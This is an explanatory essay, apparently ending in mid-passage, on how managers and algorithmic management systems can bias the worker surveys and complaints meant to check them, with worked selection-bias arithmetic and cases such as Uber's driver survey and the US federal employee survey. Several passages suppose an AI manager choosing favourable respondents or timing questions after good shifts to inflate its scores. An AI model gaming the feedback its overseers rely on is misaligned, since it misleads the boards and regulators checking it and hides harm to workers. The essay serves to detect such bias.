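# How a management system could bias the worker feedback, ratings and complaints meant to check it

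## Worker feedback as a check on management, and what the manager controls

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers, wholly or in part. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that does economic research for its mostly rich member countries, defines it similarly in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) as software, with or without artificial intelligence, that automates some or all of a human manager's tasks. Programs that draw up rotas, log hours or rank staff on a leaderboard all count. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, a brief based on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of firms in the United States have at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high figures to its broad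 definition. Only 14% of firms across the six countries have tools that penalise poor performance. The term "AI manager" is narrower still and means an AI system that itself makes management decisions about human workers, as one experimental store has tried.

Nearly two-thirds of managers who use these tools told the OECD they had at least one worry about them, most often that it is unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision. A common remedy is to consult workers about the tools, which almost two-thirds of firms do and some countries require. Some firms also run complaint channels. It is less clear how well these measures work, and the OECD calls for more research. One reason for doubt is that the manager whom workers are judging often decides who works there, who gets the questionnaire and who reads the complaints.

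### Surveys, ratings and complaints

Worker voice is what workers say about their work and their management. It travels through a feedback channel, which is the whole path from a worker's experience to the record a decision-maker reads. There are three main kinds of channel.

A survey puts the same questions to many workers at once and produces percentages. The staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS) is probably the largest published. Picker, the charity that coordinates it, reported in *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement* that 766,285 of the 1.5 million people invited answered in 2025, or 49%. Of those who answered, 58% would recommend their organisation as a place to work, down from 61% a year earlier. The Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, uses the survey results to monitor standards of quality and safety, according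 to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025).

Ratings give a particular manager a score, usually repeatedly. *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations* (Cai and Wang, 2023) describes a trial at a Chinese carmaker in which randomly chosen teams rated their managers every month. *Worker Evaluations of Managers and Productivity in China*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the trial covered 76 production teams and 1,250 workers. Workers scored their managers over eight months on qualities such as fairness, empathy and openness to suggestions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Workers Should Evaluate Their Managers*.

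A grievance channel lets workers make complaints and appeals that call for a response. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 Indian gig workers, who take rides, deliveries or household jobs one at a time through an app, along with 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. All 16 workers brought up the app's chat support. It worked well for them when an order fell through mid-delivery, but they complained of slow answers and unexplained decisions when the problem was a penalty, missing pay or deactivation (when the platform suspends or closes a worker's account). Workers could once approach a local company representative, but platforms cut most of those staff after the pandemic, and chatbots became the main way to raise a problem.

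### Principal, agent and monitors

Economists analyse arrangements like these with three roles. The principal, who may be an owner, a regulator or the public, wants to know how well an organisation is run and can step in. The agent runs it and may do so badly. The monitors see what the agent does and can tell the principal. In the NHS survey, the regulator is a principal, the hospital's management is the agent and the staff are the monitors. At the carmaker, the firm is the principal and the line managers are agents. Gig platforms are harder to fit into these roles, because a courier's complaint about a penalty goes to the company whose app imposed it. A principal with some independence from that decision would have to come from outside the company.

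The structure is difficult because the agent has power over the monitors. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) model the consequences mathematically in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. The principal first commits to how likely she is to intervene after a complaint and how likely without one. The agent then threatens the monitor with a penalty and chooses whether to misbehave. The monitor sees what the agent does and reports either "corrupt" or "not corrupt" to the principal.

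The agent sees only whether the principal intervenes, not this message. But if she rarely intervenes except after a complaint, he can infer from her intervention that the monitor complained. A harsh enough threat then keeps the monitor silent, so the agent hardly ever has to carry it out and loses very little by making it.

An absence of complaints may therefore reflect either good conduct or successful intimidation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite an earlier study of the auction site eBay, which found that 99.1% of feedback was positive. They argue that fear of retaliation makes the feedback system nearly useless. They may be right, but honest trading would also produce mostly positive feedback, and nobody can tell which explanation is correct from the percentage alone. They see the same danger when staff review their own boss, because people hold back if they suspect that the boss and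 the boss's superior share information.

The agent's only power over the monitor in this model is retaliation, meaning a penalty for complaining, answering critically or organising. There is at least hearsay evidence of retaliation on gig platforms. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said some platforms had deactivated workers who raised concerns or joined protests. A manager in a real workplace usually has other powers too, and software that handles the rota, staff records and messages combines several of them.

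### From one worker's experience to the report

In a hypothetical company, a scheduling system manages 1,000 workers. 600 are satisfied with how it manages them and 400 are not, so the true satisfaction rate is 60%. One of the 400 is a warehouse picker who keeps getting split shifts. Information about her dissatisfaction must pass through several stages before it reaches the board, and the system can interfere at every stage.

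She must also still work there when the survey is run. If the split shifts drive her out in August, a September survey of current staff will miss her, even though the board should hear from her. Staff surveys ordinarily leave out people who have left. NHS England's *2025 NHSE Staff Survey Summary Report* (2026), which covers the survey of its own employees, gives response rates calculated after removing leavers.

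A survey can reach only the workers on its sampling frame, the list from which it draws people. In the NHS, each employer compiles its own list under rules in the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2026 NHS Staff Survey Sampling Handbook* (2026). The list generally includes people who work directly for the organisation on 1 September, even if they are suspended or on parental leave. It excludes subcontractors' staff and people who have been off sick for more than a year. An outside contractor checks the list and the coordination centre checks an anonymised copy, but the centre warns that the anonymised copy will not reveal every error.

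Some managers have much more control and can decide whether to run a survey at all, and what to ask. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, had surveyed federal staff since 2002. OPM's acting director announced the removal of 13 questions on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in Ezell (2025), *2025 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey and Compliance with Recent Executive Orders*. OPM then cancelled that year's survey, although the law requires one, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that responded by launching its own. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that the survey needed to return to the administration's core priorities (E&E News, *Trump cancels federal employee survey*). Under Kupor (2026), *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*, OPM has stopped running the survey. Each agency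 now surveys its own staff and chooses the approach, timing and methodology, provided that it covers the required elements, with ten proposed questions as a minimum. This gives agencies considerable opportunity to bias their results, though it isn't evidence that any agency has done so.

A picker who receives the questionnaire may still not answer it. About half of the NHS staff invited to take the national survey did not respond. At NHS England itself, where the research company IQVIA ran the survey, 66% completed it (NHS England, 2026). Managers influence the response rate innocently, for instance by giving people paid time to fill in the form, and less innocently, by giving them reason to think that an honest answer will harm them.

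A worker's recorded answer may also differ from her opinion. She might tick "satisfied" because she fears losing shifts. Or the difference may arise later, when someone cleans the data. NHS contractors, for example, treat most single-answer questions as blank if a person has ticked two boxes. Their rules are public and apply to every employer. A manager who sorts workers' comments into categories in private has more discretion.

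Last, someone decides what to pass on. NHS England leaves units with fewer than ten staff out of its breakdown but counts them in the total, presumably so that nobody can identify individuals. But aggregation can hide poor results. Suppose ten of the 50 workers at the picker's depot are satisfied. A board that sees only the company-wide figure of 60% won't know that only 20% of the depot's workers are satisfied.

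All but the last of these stages fit into a short formula. For each worker, let

- a = 1 if she still works there, 0 if she has gone
- s = 1 if someone asks her, 0 if not
- r = 1 if she answers, 0 if not
- y = 1 if the record has her as satisfied, 0 if it has her as dissatisfied

Then, adding up over all 1,000 workers,

reported satisfaction = sum of (a × s × r × y) ÷ sum of (a × s × r)

A worker with a zero for a, s or r drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The report does not count her as dissatisfied; it does not count her at all. (Real surveys are less crude about y. The NHS converts answers into scores from 0 to 10 and weights them by occupation and size of organisation, but the same stages precede the arithmetic.)

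If everyone stays, gets the question and answers truthfully, the formula gives 600 ÷ 1,000, which is the true 60%. Missing people do no harm by themselves. When half of the satisfied and half of the dissatisfied drop out, 300 ÷ 500 is still 60%. The harm comes when the two groups drop out at different rates. Let p be the share of satisfied workers who stay, get the question and answer, and q the share of dissatisfied workers who do. With truthful answers, the reported figure is

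600p ÷ (600p + 400q)

and, so long as some satisfied workers answer, this equals 60% only when p = q. If half of the satisfied workers get through but only a quarter of the dissatisfied, 300 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied answers arrive, and the board reads that 75% of its workers are satisfied.

### Better work or a better score

The company can raise the score honestly by improving the jobs. If it abolishes split shifts and 100 of the 400 dissatisfied workers come to like their jobs, the true and reported scores both rise to 70%. Feedback gaming means raising the score by some means other than improving what it is supposed to measure, such as leaving the picker's depot off the list.

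The improvements in the Chinese trial appear genuine. Turnover fell in the teams that rated their managers, by half according to Knowledge at Wharton, and productivity rose. Neither measure comes from the ratings, so managers could not have produced these results just by pressuring workers over their ratings. Cai and Wang conclude that managers learned from the feedback and changed their behavior. The trial covered a single firm with human managers.

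Improvement can also lower the score. Suppose that in a normal year 100 of the dissatisfied workers quit before the survey, so the reported figure is 600 ÷ 900, or about 67%. Then the rotas get better, 20 of the dissatisfied workers become satisfied, and the other 380 are now willing to stay. The true figure rises from 60% to 62%, but the reported figure falls from 67% to 62%. An owner who paid managers by the score would pay this manager less for doing a better job.

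A bonus that arrives the week before the survey is harder to classify, because the money is real and a worker who says it makes her feel better about her job is telling the truth. Whether it biases the result depends on what the question is meant to measure. If the question is about the past year and the bonus is 1% of a year's pay, a large jump in the score probably reflects the timing more than the money. Suppose 100 of the 400 dissatisfied workers answer "satisfied" in bonus week, but only 20 of them would still say so a month later. The reported figure is 70% and the lasting figure is 62%, so eight of the ten extra points come from the survey's timing.

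To judge whether those eight points are gaming, it helps to ask whether the manager would have paid the same bonus on the same day with no survey coming. A long-standing Christmas bonus that happens to precede a January survey passes this test, but a bonus that is rescheduled whenever the survey is rescheduled fails it. Outsiders will often lack the evidence to apply the test, since they would need to see what the manager does when the survey dates change.

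Scores can also be biased when nobody is trying to influence them. The NHS runs a separate survey for "bank" workers, who pick up shifts as needed. To qualify in 2026, they must have received pay from the organisation, or from a shared bank it belongs to, for work or training between 1 March and 1 September. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre reasonably wants to hear from people who work there regularly, but this rule excludes bank workers with no paid work or training since February. Some of them may have been excluded because a manager stopped offering them shifts.

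Software that assigns shifts could make this worse. Kumar and Narayanan report that the Indian platforms use workers' login consistency and acceptance rates in algorithmic decisions about them, and that some workers had noticed the app giving more work to people who put in longer hours. If dissatisfied workers turn down more jobs, such a system may offer them fewer, and under a rule like the NHS one some of them would eventually drop off the survey list. This is an inference from two unconnected workplaces, and nobody has shown it happening. There is also no documented case of an AI manager deliberately skewing its workers' feedback, but this bias could arise without anyone intending it, even if the scheduling system had no information about the survey. To detect it, a regulator would have to compare the survey list with the record of who had been getting shifts.

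## Which workers are asked and which ones answer

In the hypothetical company, 600 of the 1,000 workers are satisfied. Two ordinary events are enough to raise the reported satisfaction rate from 60% to above 75%, even if every answer is truthful.

### Leavers, inactive workers and people who stay silent

Suppose a company has 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied workers, and 10% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied leave during the year. That leaves 540 satisfied and 280 dissatisfied workers, so a survey of everyone who remains would show 65.9% satisfied, up from 60%. The score is the same whether the workers quit or the company removed them. A board that sees only the score may congratulate the manager, while one that also sees turnover has some chance of noticing that the increase came from losing 180 people.

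The company then decides which of the remaining 820 workers qualify for the survey. It might include only those who worked a shift in the past week, a sensible way to avoid inactive accounts and people who no longer know what the job is like. But like the NHS rule for bank workers, this excludes people who get few shifts, who are likely to be less satisfied. If 80% of the satisfied workers and 50% of the dissatisfied ones qualify, 432 satisfied and 140 dissatisfied workers are left, and the survey result is 75.5% satisfied.

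Drivers and couriers on gig platforms rarely resign. They stop opening the app, or the app stops offering them much work, and either way they are no longer counted as "active" workers.

So far the company has invited everyone who qualifies, and all 572 have answered. A manager who can choose whom to invite has more ways to bias the results. He could pick the depots with the best rotas, or staff who have praised him before, much as some employers ask chosen employees to post reviews online. An AI manager with records on every worker could in principle predict each one's answer and invite those likely to respond favourably.

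Finally, some of the people invited don't reply, and it's hard to guess in advance which way this will bias the result. Workers who fear that the company will identify them may stay silent, but angry workers may be the keenest to answer. A high response rate limits the bias. If 95% answer, the missing 5% can't shift the result by more than five percentage points.

### The size of the bias

Each worker has an inclusion probability, which is her chance of staying, qualifying, getting an invitation and answering. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for satisfied workers and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for dissatisfied ones. If satisfaction is 1 for a satisfied worker and 0 for a dissatisfied one, then the expected bias is approximately

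bias = covariance of inclusion probability and satisfaction ÷ mean inclusion probability

The covariance measures how strongly the two quantities move together across the whole workforce. With only two groups, it equals the satisfied share times the dissatisfied share times the gap between their inclusion probabilities:

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.72 − 0.35) = 0.0888

The mean inclusion probability is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.572. Dividing 0.0888 by this mean gives 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points, the gap between the true 60% and the reported 75.5%.

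Collecting more answers through reminders reduces the bias only if the reminders raise the dissatisfied workers' response rate by a larger proportion than the satisfied workers'. Suppose that only half of the satisfied and half of the dissatisfied workers among the 572 had answered at first. The company would have had 216 satisfied and 70 dissatisfied answers, so 75.5% would have been satisfied, the same as among all 572. Reminders that brought in the other half would double both the covariance and the mean in the formula, so the bias would not change.

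The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a related identity in 2018, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies to a global Covid-19 survey. For a workforce of N people and a survey with n answers, it is

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

The data defect correlation is the correlation between being satisfied and having an answer on record, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction in the workforce. In the example, the three factors are 0.366, 0.865 and 0.490, and their product is again 0.155.

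The middle factor depends on the fraction of workers who are missing, so the error doesn't shrink in a larger company. With 100,000 workers and the same rates of leaving and qualifying, the survey would collect 57,200 answers and still be 15.5 points too high. The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be less than half a point. A random sample of ten workers would typically be about as accurate as these 57,200 answers.

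The board can't work out the data defect correlation because it has no answers from the people who are missing. Researchers who study vaccination surveys can compare them with benchmark figures from elsewhere, but nobody keeps an official count of satisfied workers. The board can still do a weaker but easy check, using payroll and rota records to see whether the people who answered had longer hours or longer service, on average, than everyone who worked there during the year.

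*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who used Meng's framework to criticise large surveys, objects that the framework leaves out every source of error except biased sampling. A rise in the measured correlation therefore need not mean that the sample got worse. In a worker survey, a gap between the score and the truth could come from missing workers or from frightened ones who tick "satisfied", which are problems that need different remedies. The paper also argues that the correlation is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. That's fair, since a constant bias cancels out when comparing two years. But the bias in a worker survey may well change, because better management also changes who stays.

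### Discounting a sample that an interested party chose

A reader who suspects selection can still use the survey figure by correcting it. The odds of satisfaction in the survey equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of satisfied workers' probability of inclusion to that of dissatisfied workers. In the example, the reported odds are 432 to 140, or 3.09, and satisfied workers are 2.06 times as likely to be included. Dividing 3.09 by 2.06 gives true odds of 1.5, which means 60% of workers are satisfied.

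An outsider won't know how much more likely satisfied workers were to be included than dissatisfied ones, but can try several ratios. Suppose a company reports 80% satisfaction, or four satisfied workers for each dissatisfied one. If satisfied workers were twice as likely to be included, the true figure is 67%. If they were four times as likely, it is 50%. The outsider can then consider whether a ratio of four is believable for that company.

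Selection usually does only harm, but Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that there are exceptions. They compare two ways an evaluator might learn about an unknown quantity, such as how well someone manages. In the first, the evaluator sees a few random observations. In the second, an interested party privately gathers a larger batch and shows the evaluator only the highest observations, as many as in the first case. The evaluator knows this and allows for it.

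Whether the evaluator ends up better or worse informed depends on how the observations vary. Suppose that workers score their manager out of ten, that the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the manager's true quality, and that their standard deviation is one point. A single random score then has a typical error of one point. If the manager collects ten scores and shows the board only the best, that score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. But the best of ten varies less from one batch to the next than a single score does, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A board that subtracts 1.5 points therefore has a better estimate than one random score would have given it. (It would do better still with all ten.)

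The result reverses with an exponential distribution, in which a few scores lie far above the rest. The best of ten scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a board learns less from it than from one random score, even if it makes the right correction. Di Tillio and colleagues prove more generally that picking the highest observations helps the evaluator when the upper tail is thin, in a particular mathematical sense, and hurts when it is thick.

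The board can correct the best score only if it knows how many scores the manager collected. If he collected 100 but the board thinks he collected ten, the best score is about 2.5 points too high and the board subtracts only 1.5, so its estimate is still about a point too high.

Attrition also differs from picking the best scores. It is closer to what statisticians call truncation, in which every observation below a cut-off is lost. Di Tillio and colleagues find that truncation harms the evaluator even when observations are normally distributed. Suppose workers' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and every worker who would score the manager below 5 has quit. If the true average, including those who quit, is 6, the remaining workers' average is about 6.3. If management gets worse and the true average falls to 5, the remaining workers' average is about 5.8. The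 measured average falls by only half a point when the true average falls by a full point, because the workers who would have given the lowest scores have quit.

A reader's suspicion can also force a manager to disclose answers he would rather hide. Suppose the board knows that he holds 100 answers and assumes that any he withholds are terrible. If he is hiding mediocre answers, he gains by showing them, since mediocre is better than terrible. The same reasoning then applies to the next worst, and in equilibrium he effectively discloses everything. Economists call this unravelling, and in the model of Di Tillio and colleagues it occurs when the interested party cannot commit to withholding some of the data. But the manager can't disclose the views of people he never asked, which is one argument for having somebody outside the company draw the sample.

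### The dispute over Uber's driver survey

Uber's surveys of its American drivers show how these problems arise when a company has a public case to make. *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2015) drew on a web survey that the polling firm Benenson Strategy Group ran at Uber's request in December 2014. The survey covered 20 market areas with 85% of Uber's US drivers. Only 11% of those invited responded, completing 601 questionnaires. A revised version of the paper (Hall and Krueger, 2016) added a second survey from November 2015, with 833 responses (the introduction gives 632) and a response rate of around 10%. Hall and Krueger report that 78% of drivers were very or somewhat satisfied with Uber in the first survey and 81% in the second.

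Jonathan Hall worked for Uber, and Alan Krueger was a Princeton economist under contract to the company, with full discretion over the report's content. Krueger told The Daily Princetonian, in *Krueger paper on Uber receives push back* (2015), that Uber had approached him for an independent analysis of data it had already collected. His discretion could therefore protect the analysis from Uber's influence, but not the selection of the sample.

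Berg and Johnston (2019), in *Too Good to Be True*, argued that the paper suffered from sample bias, leading questions and selective reporting, and that it overestimated drivers' earnings. A passage on non-response quoted in *Uber and irresistibly interesting data* cites Newsweek's interviews with drivers who said they wouldn't have answered the survey, one of whom feared retribution from the company. Hall and Krueger (2019) responded in the same issue of the journal with *Reply to the Comment by Berg and Johnston*.

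Hall and Krueger defend the sample by comparing it with Uber's own records. After weighting, the drivers who responded were not very different from all drivers in average hours or hourly earnings. This is useful evidence that many company surveys lack, but it would be reassuring only if satisfaction depended mostly on hours and pay. The comparison cannot show whether contented drivers were more likely to answer, because two drivers with the same hours and pay can feel very differently about a fare cut or an unexplained penalty.

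The New Republic offered a simpler defence in 2015, acknowledging that the response rate was low and respondents were paid, but judging these biases unlikely to explain such enthusiastic results. The odds method gives a rough test. If only half of the invited drivers were satisfied in 2014, satisfied drivers would have needed to be about 3.5 times as likely to answer as the rest, with response rates of roughly 17% and 5%. That is a big gap, but nothing in the survey rules it out. If satisfied drivers were twice as likely to answer, the true figure would be about 64%. Most of the drivers on Uber's list may well have been satisfied, but the 78% figure deserves little trust.

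Surveying current drivers also leaves out those who have already quit. The World Economics Association's *How UBER Money Dominates and Distorts Economic Research on Ride–Hailing Platforms* argues that dissatisfied drivers had probably left before the survey took place. Hall and Krueger's analysis of Uber's records shows that many drivers did leave. Of those who started in the first half of 2013, 11% became inactive within a month and only a third were still driving after two years. These figures count only drivers who completed at least four trips after their first, so they leave out anyone who gave up sooner.

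The eligibility rule may have mattered even more. Hall and Krueger describe the people surveyed in 2014 as active drivers, and define "active" as completing at least four trips in a month. By that definition, according to the 2016 version, 464,681 drivers were active in December 2015, out of 1,085,765 who had been active in at least one month since mid-2012. If the second survey used the same rule, it excluded more than half of those who had been active at some point. And because the number of active drivers was doubling about every six months, around half or more of those on the list had not been active six months earlier, so they had had little time to become disillusioned.

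Drivers can leave Uber without disliking it, however. Nearly a third of drivers in the first survey said a major reason for driving was to earn money while looking for a steady full-time job, and some of those who left must have found one. An exit survey could have distinguished them from the drivers who left because of the pay or the way Uber treated them.

The evidence that Uber hand-picked satisfied drivers is much weaker. Dellinger's *Culture of fear taints Uber driver survey, potentially skewing results* quotes a Reddit user who recalled a two-question survey from Uber about six months earlier. It asked whether drivers were satisfied and whether they would talk to the media or another firm. The user answered no to the first question and yes to the second, never heard back, and suspected that Uber kept a list of happy drivers for such surveys. But Uber's *New Survey* (2015) reports over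 400,000 active drivers, and the driver survey's 833 answers at a 10% response rate imply only about 8,000 invitations, so a random draw would also have left out nearly every driver.

Critics had a competing figure, which was no more reliable. Harry Campbell, who writes The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, polled his readers and found that only 48% of the 453 who responded were happy with Uber. The Christian Science Monitor's *How happy are Uber drivers* warned that the two surveys were not properly comparable. Campbell's blog has recruited respondents through its email list and social media, according to *Lyft & Uber Driver Survey 2020*, and drivers who seek advice online may have more complaints than those who don't. The true figure could easily lie between 48% and 78%, but averaging the two results wouldn't give a reliable estimate because both samples were self-selected.

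Agreement between samples with different biases is more useful. In a letter defending its record, Uber (2021) cited a poll the same blog ran before California's 2020 vote on Proposition 22, which let gig companies keep treating drivers as independent contractors. Over 60% of the drivers polled supported the measure, a result Uber described as fairly consistent with a representative survey by the research firm Edelman Intelligence. A bias towards contented drivers can't easily explain a similar result among the blog's readers, although Uber chose which polls to cite.

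During the pandemic, Uber surveyed all of its drivers and delivery workers in the United States and Canada and promised beforehand to publish the results whatever they were. This kept Uber from choosing whom to invite or hiding a bad result. Nearly 100,000 people answered, and 80% of them were satisfied. The announcement gives no response rate, and the large number of answers doesn't make up for that. A reader would need to know how many people received the survey and how many had stopped driving in the months before it went out.

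## When and how the question is asked

The hypothetical company now has 572 truthful answers, of which 432 (75.5%) are favourable. Suppose it pays a small bonus just before the survey, and one in ten of the 140 dissatisfied respondents ticks "satisfied" because of it. Fourteen answers change, and the company reports that 446 of the 572 (78.0%) are satisfied. This gain is much smaller than the 15.5 points that came from missing workers, but it is harder to spot, because the same people answered and comparing their hours and length of service with everyone else's won't reveal it.

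### Choosing the moment

Some of the clearest evidence that a treat can raise a score comes from universities, which use students' ratings of teaching in decisions about hiring and funding. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (2018), Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues randomly divided 118 third-year medical students into 20 groups and gave ten of the groups free access to 500 grams of chocolate cookies during a session on emergency medicine. The cookies raised the ratings, according to a discussion on the blog Supply Side Liberal. Students who share a session may also share a mood, so the trial is closer to a comparison of 20 groups than of 118 people, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The Daily Princetonian's *The sweeter side of academics* (2007) describes an earlier study in which students who ate chocolate before filling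 in the form also tended to give higher ratings.

*Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure* reports that students often give higher scores at the end of the week. A rating of emergency medicine teaching shouldn't depend on the day of the week or on cookies, since neither is part of the teaching.

News about pay probably matters more to workers than cookies do to students. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022), in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, studied workers at Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes, around its annual pay rise in 2016. In May the workers expected about $23 more a month on average. In June they got about $6. If the firm had wanted a flattering satisfaction score, it would have done better to ask in May, while people were still hopeful. (It asked after the rise, and the results were interesting for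 another reason, discussed below.)

Even with no good news to announce, a manager can raise a survey's result by not scheduling it in a bad week. Suppose 63% of a warehouse's workers are satisfied in each of 40 ordinary weeks and 50% in each of the 12 weeks of the peak season. The yearly average is 60%. A survey in any ordinary week gives 63%, which is correct for that week but three points too high for the year.

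Software that messages workers one by one can question each of them just after a good shift, so it doesn't have to wait for a good week. Suppose 60% of shifts go well, and workers say they are satisfied after 80% of good shifts and 30% of bad ones. The satisfaction score would be 60% if the questions followed randomly chosen shifts (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%), and 80% if they followed only good ones. The dates would not look suspicious, because questions would go out to some workers every day of the month. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to compare the shifts just before each question with the other shifts. An AI manager that both assigned the shifts and sent out the survey would have the data to time its questions this way.

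### Reporting the best of several periods

A manager can also bias a score after the surveys are over by choosing which month's result to report. Suppose 60% of workers are satisfied all year, and the company surveys a fresh random sample every month. With about 267 answers a month, the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After ten months, the manager puts the highest result in the annual report.

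The expected error is

expected excess = σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading and m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws, m is about 1.54, so the best month should look about 3 × 1.54 = 4.6 points too high. The report would typically show nearly 65% satisfaction although nothing had changed all year. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten readings is more than 3 points too high.

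The expected excess grows with the number of readings. It is 1.7 points for the better of two periods, 3.1 for the best of four quarters and 6.8 for the best of 52 weeks. It is smaller if the errors are related, as they might be when the same unrepresentative panel answers every month. For the best of ten months, it falls from 4.6 to 3.3 points if half of the error variance is common to all ten.

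The board would do better to ask for all ten readings, as it would if it were shown only the best of ten workers' scores. Their average has no upward bias, and its standard deviation is only about 0.95 points.

Frequent staff surveys are in fashion. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, the US government's personnel agency, wants federal agencies to survey staff more than once a year, and OPM surveys its own staff every quarter, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Ends FEVS, Highlights Strong Accountability in Quarterly Survey*. Frequent surveys can catch problems sooner and make it harder for managers to time a survey to avoid a bad month. But they also give managers more results to choose from, especially if workers are asked every day, as at Amazon. A fixed schedule and a promise to publish all results would keep the benefits and remove most of the risk of managers picking favorable ones.

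### Wording, answer options and effort

The Indian garment workers' answers show how much depends on which question a company asks. More than half said they were extremely satisfied with their job, and more than half said the same about their supervisor and about their working environment. But more than half were somewhat or extremely dissatisfied with their wages. A firm could truthfully report either result. The survey also included six statements about working life. Between 6% and 16% of workers gave a negative answer to each statement about their supervisor, and just over 20% agreed that mistakes were held against them. Each of these figures alone suggests a mostly contented workforce, yet over half of the workers gave a negative answer to at least one of the six statements.

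Whether a statement is positive or negative also matters, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose a tenth of workers do this, and the rest split 60 to 40 in their manager's favour. Then 64% will agree with "My manager treats me fairly", but 46% will agree with "My manager treats me unfairly", which implies that only 54% think the manager is fair. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the wording. Survey designers often include both kinds of statement so that these errors partly cancel out.

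Earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones by bringing things to mind. A worker who reaches "Overall, how satisfied are you?" may be thinking about flexibility if she has just answered three questions about flexible hours, or about penalties if the three questions were about unexplained penalties. Neither order is neutral, but a company can measure how much the order matters by randomising it and comparing the results.

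Sometimes a form doesn't include the answer a worker wants to give. One of OPM's proposed questions for federal staff is about what happens to poor performers, and the possible answers include "There are no poor performers in my work unit". Without that option, a worker whose unit has none would have to skip the question or say something false. A worker who thinks her job is terrible faces the same choice if an app offers only "great", "good" and "okay", so the record will show no complaints.

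A subtler method is to open the form with "satisfied" already selected, since some workers will submit it without changing the answer. In the example, if one in ten of the 140 dissatisfied respondents did this, 446 of the 572 answers would again be "satisfied". The default would raise the score as much as the bonus did, at no cost.

Unequal effort has a similar effect. Many feedback forms finish at once after a good score but ask for reasons after a bad one, which helps the company learn what to fix. But if the form only counts once the worker has submitted it, and a fifth of the dissatisfied respondents give up at the follow-up questions, 432 satisfied and 112 dissatisfied answers remain, giving a score of 79.4%. Saving the first answer before asking for reasons would avoid the problem.

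### Deciding whether to ask at all

A manager who expects bad results may prefer not to run a survey. The most prominent recent case of an employer not running one is OPM's cancellation of the 2025 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), though OPM said it did this to bring the survey into line with the administration's priorities. Federal News Network's *After months of postponing, OPM opts to fully cancel 2025 FEVS* (2025) reported that the announcement followed months of delay.

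Whatever the motive for not running the official survey, the government published no official figure for morale in a year when it pushed staff to return to the office, offered deferred resignations and cancelled union contracts. The Partnership for Public Service's replacement survey got 11,000 responses, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. The last official survey, in 2024, got 674,000, according to a critical commentary, Federal News Network's *What the OPM memo means for the future of the FEVS* (2026). The replacement suggested a steep fall in morale, but it isn't directly comparable with earlier years and OPM questioned its data. Caution about the replacement is reasonable, but there would have been less need for one if OPM had run the official survey.

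OPM formally ended the government-wide survey in November 2026 (Wagner, *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*, 2026). Agencies must now ask ten questions, which replace an earlier 16. OPM's proposal dropped the questions on workload, job satisfaction and whether employees would recommend their organisation as a place to work, and added two about poor performers (Federal News Network, *OPM’s overhauls to FEVS pose both opportunities and risks, workforce experts say*, 2026). The final list covers matters such as understanding the agency's goals, accountability, recognition and feedback from managers, according to a federal employees' association's account in *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

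There is a case for these changes. Kupor complained that the old survey had come to be used for "vanity metrics" such as rankings of the best places to work, and an agency can't do much with a satisfaction score that doesn't show what is wrong. Some outside experts also think that agencies should write questions to suit their own staff. One, the former OPM official Peter Bonner, called decentralisation long overdue but couldn't see how a survey of employee satisfaction could leave out satisfaction. OPM itself apparently still finds one of the dropped questions useful. In its quarterly survey in June 2026, it asked its own staff whether they would recommend the agency as a place to work.

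The new system also makes it hard to tell whether things are getting better or worse. Agencies can survey everyone or a sample, and make the survey anonymous or send each person a unique link. Under the July proposal, which the Federal Register printed just before OPM and MSPB's *Promoting Employee Accountability* (2026), each agency may decide which results to publish but must send its results to OPM and the White House budget office. According to Sandiford's *Agencies face a push to send out required federal employee survey*, the new questions became compulsory only for surveys from 30 November, with a deadline of 31 December for the 2026 round. Agencies that surveyed staff earlier in the year may therefore have used different questions from those that waited.

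If an agency's score rises after these changes, the cause could be better management, easier questions or a different mix of respondents. To separate these, the agency could give the old questions to a random half of its staff and the new ones to the other half for a year. Any difference between the halves, beyond chance, would come from the questions.

### Surveys that change what they measure

Asking workers about their satisfaction can itself change how they behave. The best evidence comes from Shahi Exports, because it chose at random which workers to ask.

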